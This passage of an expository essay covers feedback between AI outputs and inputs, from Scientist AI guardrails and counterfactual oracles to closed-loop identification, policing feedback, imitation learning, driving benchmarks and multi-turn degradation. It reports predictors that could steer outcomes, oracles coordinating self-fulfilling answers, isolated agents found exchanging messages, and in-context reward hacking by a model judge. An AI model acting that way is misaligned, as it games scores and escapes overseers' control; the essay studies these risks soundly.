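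The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), compared with saying nothing. If the harm is a bank run, announcing a forecast of 0.99 raises its log-odds by about 5.4, while announcing 0.3 leaves them unchanged. The scaffold withholds any answer whose effect reaches a chosen threshold.

Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance through symmetry. If relabelling possible futures leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one of their examples, a point moves one step left or right along a line, and any forecast that gives a step to the right a probability between ¼ and ¾ comes true. Accuracy alone would therefore let a predictor draw the point towards any position. But left and right are symmetric,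 so a consequence-invariant predictor must give a step to the right from position z the same probability as a step to the left from −z. At zero, both probabilities must be ½. The predictor therefore can't draw the point towards position 5 from both sides, although it could still draw it towards zero.

The exact posterior has this symmetry, but a real predictor only approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the chance of harm too much even behind the guardrail:

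Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If one predictor in a hundred makes each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

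The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the share could be far larger without independence. A neural network that has learned one false rule, such as "gradual influence is harmless", could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a pattern would still be rare and that nothing in training favours it. But no one can calculate C or R in practice, so the bound gives the argument a structure but doesn't show that the risk is small.

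The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it, and they leave open whether the guarantees hold when several predictors interact. *AI Safety*, from September 2026, places Scientist AI inside a larger system with independent checks and operational controls. For instance, when an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor's estimate of the consequences would be one of several safeguards.

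### Influence that returns by other routes

These designs remove the reward for steering, but outputs can still influence inputs. A critic can object that this will always happen, through readers, other AI systems or later training, but influence through readers doesn't defeat the designs. A forecast may still start a bank run, but training has not selected it for doing so. Whether the forecast is safe to publish is a separate question, which Scientist AI leaves to the guardrail.

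Other AI systems are a more serious problem for counterfactual oracles. If an erasure hides one oracle's answer and its users then ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's reward depends on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure, but a developer can't stop other companies from asking their own systems. Hubinger and colleagues add that another model may predict what the hidden answer would have been, and people may act on that prediction. Similar models might also reason that their outputs will match, and choose a forecast that comes true if they all make it.

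Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predictor should predict what would happen in a world with no powerful AI at all, not just one where people ignore its answer. This may be hard to arrange, because a predictor that assigns a high probability to powerful AI being common may treat its absence as so unlikely that something strange must explain it, such as a hostile AI hiding the evidence. Predicting only past events prevents the answer from directly influencing what it predicts, but limits what people can ask.

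Designers can't assume that systems are separate. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that AI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages.

A predictor's outputs are hardest to keep out of the data used for later training. Bengio and colleagues let the next predictor train on the effects of an earlier one's answers, recorded like any other events. This doesn't reward the earlier predictor for causing those effects. If the records include enough cases with different announcements, the next predictor could learn that announcing a 0.99 probability of a bank run causes one. Without such cases, it may learn only that forecasts of 0.99 come true, and ordinary retraining could then converge on that forecast.

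Selection between predictors can also restore the reward for steering. Suppose a company trains twenty predictors by an approved method, releases them all and keeps the one with the best record. A predictor that announced a 0.99 chance of a run and caused one will usually have a better record than one that announced 0.3, so the company will tend to keep it. Population-based training similarly kept the learners that invested in their own future inputs. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from selecting versions this way. But customers also compare forecasters by their records, and rules about training don't stop them from choosing the one that caused the run.

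## What records of a system at work reveal about it

Designers often can't prevent a system's outputs from affecting its inputs, so people may have to study the system through records made while feedback is running. An auditor, for example, may have only a company's logs. Engineers are often in the same position. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) explains that production plants and heating systems depend on feedback control, which is expensive to turn off. The question is whether an analyst can recover the system's own rule from such a record, or only the joint behaviour of the system and its environment.

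### The behavioural illusion

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that psychologists had mistaken properties of the environment for properties of people and animals. Consider a system that tries to keep its input at a preferred value r. Its output is K times the remaining error, and the environment adds a disturbance d to that output:

y = K(r − x) and x = y + d.

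A driver keeping a car in its lane in a crosswind is roughly such a system, with the car's position as x, the steering as y and the wind as d. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = K(r − d)/(1 + K).

Suppose an observer measures how much the output changes when d rises by one unit.

| System's sensitivity K | Effect of one unit of y on x | Change in y per unit of d |
|---|---|---|
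| 100 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 200 | 1 | −0.995 |
| 100 | 2 | −0.498 |

Doubling the system's sensitivity hardly changes the response, while doubling the environment's sensitivity halves the response. If the observer's measurement of −0.990 is accurate only to within 0.005, K could be anywhere between 66 and 199.

A sensitive system must produce whatever output cancels the disturbance. If the environment turns an output y into an effect g(y), the output is close to g⁻¹(r − d), which depends on the environment and on r but not on K. Powers called this a behavioural illusion, because the curve relating stimulus to response looks like a law of behaviour. For example, a bird with eyes fixed in its head turns exactly as far as a passing bug moves. Any bird that keeps the bug's image centred must turn by that amount, so the match is not evidence of a finely calibrated brain.

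Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose an animal keeps its supply at two pellets a minute. It will press 20 times a minute if each pellet takes 10 presses, and 40 times if each takes 20. If someone adds one free pellet a minute, the animal will press half as often. These predictions use one fact about the animal, its preferred supply, and Powers noted that they match what experimenters usually see.

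### The tracking experiments

Powers tested the analysis on practised volunteers, who used a handle to hold a bar of light level with a row of dots on a screen. A computer set the bar's position by adding a slowly varying random disturbance to the handle's position. The volunteers could see the bar but not the disturbance. In runs of about a minute, the bar typically strayed from its target by about 2 per cent of full scale. Powers estimated that the loop gain, which is K times the environment's effect, was at least 30 in size for most volunteers.

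The volunteers moved the handle and could see only the bar, not the disturbance. The correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above 0.99 in size, while the bar's correlation with either of them was normally below 0.1.

In another experiment, the computer made the handle a third as effective near the centre of the screen as at the edges. The bar stayed just as steady, and the handle's movements followed the inverse of the computer's function, as predicted. Most volunteers noticed nothing. Powers then reversed the handle's effect near the centre, so that an attempt to correct an error there made it worse. Some volunteers complained that the handle was broken, but they learned to skip across that region and followed the predicted curve everywhere else.

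The record of such a system can still contain the missing relationship between input and output in another form, so Powers went too far in concluding that the basis of experimental psychology breaks down for these systems. Powers's data suggested that the volunteers moved the handle at a speed proportional to the error, dy/dt = k(r − x). Over a long record, a quantity that stays within a fixed range has almost no correlation with its own rate of change. The bar can therefore determine the handle's speed while being uncorrelated with the handle's position, and an analyst could find the connection by comparing the bar with the speed.

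Faster disturbances would also reveal more about the system. If the disturbance takes about six seconds to complete a cycle, the handle's swings are 0.995 times as large as the disturbance's when k is 10 per second and 0.999 times as large when k is 20. If a cycle takes about 0.6 seconds, the ratios are 0.71 and 0.89. Powers's analysis deliberately leaves out changes too fast for the system to follow.

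Even slow disturbances reveal what a system is trying to achieve. In another experiment, the volunteers used one handle to move four bars, each with its own disturbance, and each volunteer chose one bar to keep steady. Powers could identify the chosen bar because it varied much less than it would have if the handle's movements had been unrelated to that bar's disturbance. Covering that bar with cardboard ended the volunteer's control of it, while covering the others had no effect. An auditor could similarly change an AI agent's budget or deadline and see which effects the agent works to undo.

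### What an ordinary regression finds

Most systems also vary for reasons of their own. Setting r to zero and adding a random term n to the output gives

y = −Kx + n and x = y + d.

An analyst might fit a straight line to the recorded values of x and y and take its slope as −K. But solving the two equations gives x = (n + d)/(1 + K) and y = (n − Kd)/(1 + K). If n and d are independent, the fitted slope is

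(var n − K var d)/(var n + var d).

For K = 10, the result depends on which source of variation is larger.

| Sources of variation | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Only the disturbance | −10 |
| var n = 0.1 × var d | −9 |
| var n = var d | −4.5 |
| var n = 10 × var d | 0 |
| Only the system's own variation | +1 |

Collecting more data doesn't help, because an unusually high output raises the input that the regression uses to explain it. The input and the random term are therefore correlated however long the record is. In the fourth row, the analyst would conclude that the system ignores its input. In the last row, the slope describes the environment, which returns every output unchanged. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives the general form of that case, in which methods that don't specify which variable causes which recover the inverse of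 the feedback.

Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives a corresponding formula for each frequency. The same record can therefore give a good estimate of how the system responds to slow changes but a bad estimate of how it responds to fast ones.

### How engineers identify systems under feedback

Engineers call estimating a system's rule from data "system identification". In the direct method, they ignore the feedback and fit a model that predicts each output from the inputs so far and the earlier outputs. This can work because feedback takes time, so the new random part of an output can't have affected earlier inputs. The model estimates Pr(yₜ | x₁,…,xₜ, y₁,…,yₜ₋₁), and the product of these probabilities is the interface. If no hidden cause links inputs and outputs, engineers can therefore use a record made with feedback to learn how the system would respond without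 it.

The model must also describe how the system's noise, n, persists over time. If a high value of n tends to last, it raises both the next input and the next output, and the bias returns. An exercise from Linköping University shows this with 10,000 measurements from a simulated loop. A model with the right equation for the system but no description of the noise was very different from the true system, while one that also described the noise was very close.

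Even a perfect model can fail if the record contains too little variation. Gustavsson and colleagues give an example that, in the notation used here, is

yₜ = p yₜ₋₁ + b xₜ + noise, with xₜ = g yₜ₋₁.

The record then shows only that each output is (p + bg) times the last one, plus noise. Suppose g = 1 and the multiple is 0.8. The system could have p = 0.6 and b = 0.2, or p = 0.2 and b = 0.6. In the same way, an assistant might repeat a claim because it remembers making it or because the web returns it, and the two cases might look the same in its logs. Even if we know g, we have to change it to tell which pair of values is right. At g = 0.5, the multiple is 0.7 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Gustavsson and colleagues therefore recommend switching between feedback rules during the experiment. They also show that engineers generally can't tell from the finished record whether the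 problem occurred, so they have to plan for it in advance.

Another solution is to use an outside signal that the loop doesn't affect. In the regression example, suppose the analyst can measure d. A one-unit increase in d changes y by −K/(1 + K) and x by 1/(1 + K), so the ratio of the changes is −K, however large the system's own variation is. With K = 10, the changes are −0.909 and 0.091. Engineers use the two-stage method to apply this idea to signals that vary over time. They estimate the part of the input that the outside signal caused, then fit the output to that part alone. If they know the environment's rule exactly, they can also calculate K from the change in y, but with this indirect method, any error in the assumed rule carries over to the result.

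Strong feedback makes all these estimates less precise. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, describe it as a known result that accuracy is poor at frequencies where control works well. Good control removes most of the outside signal from the input, so the analyst has little left to measure. With K = 10, equal variances and 10,000 independent observations, the standard error of the estimate is 0.11. If the environment returns ten times each output instead of the output itself, the standard error rises to 1.01. However, Gustavsson and colleagues point out that the most informative experiment may include feedback.

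An outside signal reduces the bias in neural networks and other nonlinear systems but doesn't remove it. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that the remaining bias is second order, so halving the noise cuts it to roughly a quarter. The estimate is guaranteed to approach the truth only for linear systems, where positive and negative noise cancel on average.

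### When outputs decide what gets recorded

Feedback can also determine which events enter the record. Police discover crime only where they patrol, so a program that sends patrols to places with more recorded crime influences what data it receives. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two districts, A and B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. Whenever the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. Here y is the choice of district, x is what the officer finds there, and the urn is the system's memory.

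If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of A balls settles at a random value. If the model starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, the share of visits to B approaches 100 per cent, even though patrols in the model do not affect crime.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first district should get 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share in their urn model converged to 100 per cent. Including crimes that residents report reduces the error, because those reports don't depend on patrols. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the paper's formula still gives the first district about 60 per cent of patrols.

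The correction is to discard incidents more often in places that police visit more often. Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates, but 90 per cent of visits go to A. The officer will discover nine crimes in A for each one in B. If the program keeps 10 per cent of the incidents from A and 90 per cent of those from B, it adds equal numbers from each district. With this change, the urn appeared to converge to the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to data entering PredPol, a commercial policing program, without altering the program. Its predictions were still noisy, but they then fluctuated around the correct shares.

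The filter works because the analyst knows how likely each visit was and neither district has a zero chance of a visit. If officers stopped going to B altogether, no reweighting could recover its crime rate. The method also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate in both districts. If they search one district more thoroughly, the corrected data will still be wrong.

### Randomising the outputs

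A record of a system's outputs is not generally enough to show what they caused. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows this for predictive models, and *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, calls it an important obstacle in practice. A deterministic model gives everyone with the same recorded features the same prediction, so people with the same features can't be compared under different predictions. If patients with a high predicted risk die more often, the prediction may have changed their treatment, or they may have been sicker. Some records contain a natural comparison. For example, students just above and just below the Wisconsin cutoff were nearly alike but received different amounts of help.

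Without such a comparison, the analyst can assign predictions at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases this takes. Let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities of the outcome after a prediction of "no" and of "yes". At the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] ÷ [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

cases. If the prediction raises the probability from 30 to 40 per cent, N is 175. If it raises it only to 31 per cent, N is about 16,300. Even these numbers are low, because a test of this size detects the effect only about half the time, and detecting it four times in five takes about twice as many cases. The simplest version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike, so opposite effects on two groups could cancel out. And in medicine, random predictions could be unethical.

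Adding a little noise to the usual outputs is less disruptive. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) consider a search engine that predicts whether a page is news. Pages that get many clicks look more like news, so the search engine features them, and they get still more clicks. Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be strongly correlated even without this loop, because a news page usually stays a news page. The researchers therefore add a random number ν to each prediction before the search engine uses it. Since ν is unrelated to anything else about the page, it can affect tomorrow's prediction only through feedback.

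If raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β, regressing tomorrow's predictions on the noise ν estimates β. The standard error is the standard deviation of the natural variation in tomorrow's predictions, divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by √n, where n is the number of pages. If those standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.25, 100,000 pages give a standard error of about 0.006. Using today's prediction to explain some of the natural variation makes the estimate more precise.

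Wager and colleagues also extended the method to feedback that follows a curve or jumps. Their pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine, but they simulated the feedback by altering historical logs. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though that feedback broke one of the method's assumptions. This is good evidence that the method can detect feedback in realistic data, but it does not show that feedback occurred in live use.

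The method works even if nobody knows how the feedback travels, but it can miss feedback that passes through an aggregate, such as an average. Suppose every driver's travel time depends on the average of all the routes a navigation app recommends. Independent noise added to each driver's recommendation almost disappears from that average, and whatever remains affects all drivers alike, so comparing drivers would show no feedback even though the recommendations cause the traffic jam. To detect this feedback, the app would have to vary its recommendations for whole cities or whole days at a time.

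### Separating effects by doing nothing

An agent learning about the world has a similar problem, because its inputs mix the effects of its own actions with everything else. Biologists call self-caused input "reafference" and externally caused input "exafference". Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, describe an early experiment with a fly inside a striped cylinder. When the cylinder rotates, the fly turns to compensate. When the fly itself turns, it doesn't compensate, even though the stripes move across its eyes in much the same way. If an experimenter rotates the fly's head by 180 degrees, so that its eyes swap places, the fly starts to spin when it moves. A common explanation, also given for human eye movements, is that the fly uses a copy of its motor command to predict what it will see, and reacts only to the difference between the prediction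 and what it sees.

This doesn't explain how an agent could learn which changes to predict from its commands. Wilkins and Stathis define the self-caused effect of an output y by comparing it with doing nothing, written ∅:

effect of y = E[xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, do(y)] − E[xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, do(∅)].

The method trains a neural network to predict how the input will change after each action, including ∅. Subtracting its prediction for ∅ from its prediction for y leaves the change that the agent caused. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, the method attributed gravity to the environment, whereas a walking robot in earlier work, which had learned on flat ground, treated gravity as part of the effect of its own movements. In the video game Freeway, the method separated the chicken that the agent moves from the passing cars. In a 3D scene, it distinguished the agent's own rotation from that of the platform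 beneath it, even when the two rotations partly cancelled out.

The network needs enough examples of the agent doing nothing in similar situations, or its prediction for ∅ is a guess. The method also assumes that the agent's choices depend only on what it observes. Wilkins and Stathis tested it only for effects on the next input, but a search assistant's effects may take weeks to reach its inputs. Doing nothing is also harder to define for an assistant, because a user who gets no answer may ask another assistant. The comparison then measures the effect of answering instead of staying silent, which may not be what the developer wants to know.

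### Logs from language models

Language models often produce the necessary randomness in normal use, because they usually choose each word at random from probabilities that the developer can record. Given everything the model has read, that choice is independent of the user's intentions and the state of the web. If the same prompt sometimes produces a recommendation for one restaurant and sometimes for another, the developer can compare what users and websites do next, weighting rare answers more heavily as Ensign and colleagues' correction suggests. The comparison fails if the logs omit part of what the model read, or if the developer makes the model always choose the most probable word. Whole answers rarely repeat exactly, so the developer must also group them by some feature, such as the restaurant they recommend.

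*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies the uncertainty in conclusions drawn from such systems. One of its tests uses a router, a program that chooses which language model handles each request and keeps updating itself as it runs. The paper constructs confidence regions for the performatively stable model and widens them because retraining hasn't yet reached that model. An analyst who ignored this gap would be too confident.

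A developer who has the model's weights can measure the model's interface more easily than the environment's, because the developer can run a frozen model on any input. An outside auditor with only the logs has to estimate both, and can learn little about responses to inputs that never occurred.

### Evidence for each view

People who treat inputs as given can use noise injection to check that feedback is weak. A low correlation between outputs and later inputs isn't enough, since Powers's volunteers controlled the bar almost completely while its position was nearly uncorrelated with the handle's. People who want to make inputs independent by design can use the same kind of check. A counterfactual oracle already allows one, because it in effect does nothing when its answer is randomly erased. Comparing outcomes after erased and published answers shows what publication changes.

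Powers's results support the view that a system and its environment are one for practical purposes. Predicting a well-controlled loop requires knowing the environment's rule and the system's goal, and further details of the system add little. But engineers can often work out those details when they have an outside signal or can change the feedback, which supports analysing the system and its environment separately.

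Random changes to individual outputs can't show whether the environment depends on the policy, just as the self-driving car's test days couldn't. To test that, the experimenter would have to assign whole policies to different places and leave them there long enough for people to adapt.

A simple experiment based on Wager and colleagues' linear model could help decide between the views. Suppose an output y raises the next input by γy, and the system multiplies its input by w, so the feedback is β = wγ. If w = 2 and noise injection gives β = 0.6, then γ = 0.3. The developer then releases a system with w = 1, waits for people to adapt, and injects noise again. If the environment's rule is independent of the policy, γ stays the same and β should be 0.3. If β is clearly different, and nothing else has changed, the environment has responded to the new policy.

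## Whether tests on fixed inputs predict behaviour under feedback

Before release, a developer has no record of the system in use, so they usually have to rely on tests with fixed inputs. These tests may leave out inputs that feedback would produce. Researchers have compared such tests with behaviour under feedback in imitation learning, driving and conversation. The tests predicted that behaviour well in some cases, but in others systems with better test scores behaved worse under feedback.

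### How one mistake leads to others

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy a teacher from recordings. Suppose a system trained to copy a human driver chooses the wrong output with probability ε at each step on inputs from the driver's recordings. If errors don't affect later inputs, the expected number of errors in a run of T steps is εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is one error in ten runs on average.

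Now suppose that an error does affect later inputs. The car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the human driver never went, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get back. In the worst case, the learner gets every remaining step wrong. Until its first error, it receives the same inputs as the teacher would, so the chance of an error somewhere in the run is at most εT. An error costs at most T points, so the expected cost is at most

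εT × T = εT².

The bound is 10 points, a hundred times the loss without feedback. It is pessimistic because an error at step t spoils only the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Summing ε(T − t + 1) over all T steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, or about 5 points.

A learner that recovers does much better. If it always gets back on course within k steps, the cost is at most εkT, which is 0.5 points for k = 5. But costs can also grow faster than T² when nothing limits the cost of a step. Let zₜ be the car's distance from its proper course, and suppose that every step adds a small steering error e to whatever remains of the earlier deviation:

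zₜ₊₁ = a zₜ + e.

| a | Distance from course after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10e |
| 1 | 100e |
| 1.1 | about 138,000e |

A test on recorded inputs measures only e, which is the same in all three rows. The factor a depends on the car and the road as well as the learner. As with retraining, the outcome depends mostly on whether each round shrinks or magnifies the deviations.

### Training on the learner's own inputs

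Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the learner on recordings of the teacher.
2. Let the learner act, and record the inputs it receives.
3. Ask the teacher what the right output would have been for each of those inputs.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The dataset soon includes examples of the car at the edge of the road and of how to steer back. The developer can also measure the error rate ε on inputs that result from the learner's own outputs, so the expected number of errors in a run of T steps is εT even with feedback. If one wrong output loses at most u points when the teacher takes over afterwards, the expected total loss is at most uεT points. On an open road u is small, but beside a cliff it could be as large as T, which would make the bound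 quadratic in T again.

DAgger, like Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, needs a teacher who can respond to whatever the learner does. The learner will also make mistakes early in training, which is dangerous if it is driving on a real road.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that recordings alone can sometimes be enough. A simple version of the argument counts faulty runs instead of faulty steps. Suppose a developer has n recorded runs of a teacher who always responds to the same history in the same way. The developer has K candidate policies, one of them identical to the teacher, and picks one that matches every recording. A candidate that would depart from the teacher in a share δ of runs matches all n recordings with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−δn). So, with probability at least 1 − η, the chosen policy departs from the teacher in at most

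ln(K/η) / n

of new runs. For 10,000 recordings, a million candidates and η = 0.01, this is 0.18 per cent, whether a run lasts ten steps or a million.

If the total payoff of a run always lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is therefore at most 0.0018, however long the run is. If a run can lose a point at every step, the expected loss is at most 0.0018T, which grows linearly rather than quadratically with T. The older bound is still correct, but longer recordings contain more evidence, so a policy that matches all of them tends to have a smaller ε.

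The paper proves its result for learners trained with logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner for giving a low probability to what the teacher did. The result also requires that the total payoff stay within a fixed range and that the set of candidate policies not be too complex. Under these conditions, and when the policy to copy is deterministic, methods like DAgger can't improve on learning from recordings without further assumptions. They can still help when the learner needs a different rule for each step, because the number of candidates then grows rapidly with T. The simple argument also requires a candidate that matches the teacher exactly. A learner that outputs a continuous steering angle never matches exactly, so the argument doesn't apply to the drifting car.

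### Replayed drives and simulated drives

Developers of self-driving cars test planning software both on fixed inputs and under feedback. In an open-loop test, they replay a recorded drive and score the path the software proposes. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the software's decisions and calculates the car's next inputs.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for seven driving planners. They compared the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path with the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that planners closer to the human path always scored higher. The seven pairs in their table give about −0.14, and with so few planners neither figure is distinguishable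 from zero. The planner closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. They also cite an earlier finding that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, without any information about the road.

Tests on fixed inputs predict behaviour under feedback much better when they use a better score. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a four-second planned path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that this score tracked closed-loop results more closely than distance-based scores did. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive for eight planners. A rough 95 per cent interval for this correlation is 0.5 to 0.98. Part of the correlation comes from the gap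 between weak and strong planners. It is only 0.6 among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between.

The replay misses the later effects of driving slowly. A planner called SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM, but it came fifth in the closed loop, where slow driving is penalised. Wang and colleagues point out that driving slightly too slowly for four seconds makes little difference. Over a whole route, though, the car may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. NAVSIM's progress measure correlated with the closed-loop score at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for its collision measure.

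*iPad* (2025) reports a sharper disagreement between replay scores and closed-loop driving. Its tests covered 20 versions saved during training for each of two variants of one planner. Versions that made better progress in the replay also drove better in the closed loop, but versions with better collision scores in the replay drove worse in the closed loop. This is probably because the recorded cars didn't react. A car that cuts in ahead of another looks safe in a replay because the other car carries on as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve.

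Replays may still be a good way to track one design as it improves. According to Wang and colleagues, a team at Waymo found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures follow a power law within one family of planners as data and computing power increase. The relationship does not hold across different architectures. The iPad result suggests that the choice of open-loop score matters even within one design.

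Closed-loop tests also have errors. The same planner's Bench2Drive score varies by about five points from run to run, and simulated drivers may behave unrealistically. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends at least one test based on real recordings and one in which the surroundings react. *DriveE2E* (2025) offers a compromise that recalculates what the car sees as it moves but keeps the other vehicles on their recorded paths. It therefore includes feedback through the car's own position but not through other drivers. A developer who ran the same planner in a full replay, this hybrid and a fully reactive simulation could see which kind of feedback caused a failure.

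### A judge inside the loop

Language models can have a similar problem within a single session, while their weights stay fixed. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model learns from feedback in its context how to raise its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure, or even while getting worse at it. Methods that remove incentives to steer during training don't directly prevent this, because no training takes place during the session.

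*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which two copies of a model revised 23 college application essays. One copy acted as judge, giving each essay comments and a score out of ten, and the other rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, the researchers compared the judge's scores with those of human annotators who used the same criteria and saw one essay at a time.

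With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. But a copy of the judge outside the loop, shown the essays one at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The judge would therefore have looked reliable in a test on fixed essays. The gap appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it widened when that number rose from one to three. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that the shared history leads author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way.

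They also describe another team's experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic too. In that case the score itself may have been accurate, but it didn't account for toxicity.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores for its later essays rose. Both models are now several generations old, so the essay experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its current size.

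### Models that read their own mistakes

A language model's context contains its earlier outputs, so one mistake can lead to another even if nobody responds to the first. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

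If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, that probability stays above one half for 68 steps. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes. Its accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on.

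Longer contexts alone could have caused the decline. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied the share that were wrong. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Making the model larger reduced the harm from long contexts but not from earlier mistakes.

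The researchers chose the whole history in this experiment, so it is also a test on fixed inputs. An ordinary benchmark would have missed the problem because it doesn't include histories full of the model's own errors. The frozen model can already take such histories as input, so the fault lies in the choice of test inputs.

Letting the Qwen3 models think before they answered removed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than to continue a text in a similar way. Another is that the software deleted their thinking from earlier turns, so they reasoned from scratch on each turn. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped models that didn't think first, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns. Telling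 models to check their earlier answers didn't reliably help.

The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a counter remained reliable where the running total had failed, and noted that the counter only requires the model to add one each time.

It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in real work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that similar behaviour occurred in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. They caution that whether a step in these tasks was a mistake is often a matter of opinion.

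### One prompt or a conversation

Most benchmarks give a model the whole task at once, while people often explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by splitting 600 benchmark tasks into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, a user might first ask how long it will take Jay to prepare for a snowball fight, then say that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, and later add that some of them melt. The study covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations.

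Performance was 39 per cent lower on average in conversation than with the original prompt. When the researchers put all the pieces into one prompt as a list, models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. They ran each task ten times. The score in a good run, at the 90th percentile, fell by 16 per cent in conversation, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The same model could therefore do well in one conversation and badly in another about the same task.

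Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and then relied too much on those answers. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. They also wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions. This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking prevents self-conditioning, but that finding comes from the running-total task, which never requires the model to guess what the user wants.

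In a conversation, unlike a single prompt, information arrives in pieces and the model's own replies become part of its input. Only the second difference is feedback. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) separates the two in six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting the model's earlier replies, while keeping everything the user had said, raised the accuracy of the final answer in all six models, by between 2.4 and 12.1 percentage points. Wrong replies biased later answers, but deleting the earlier replies recovered only part of the accuracy lost relative to a single prompt.

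### Which effects have shrunk

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated its six tasks with current models. The loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, extended the test to users who change their minds. The user may reveal details gradually, revise them, or switch to a related task. Every conversation ends with the original benchmark question, so the original answer key still applies. These are the results for GPT-5.5, in per cent:

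| Task | One prompt | Details revealed gradually | Task switched | All three kinds of change |
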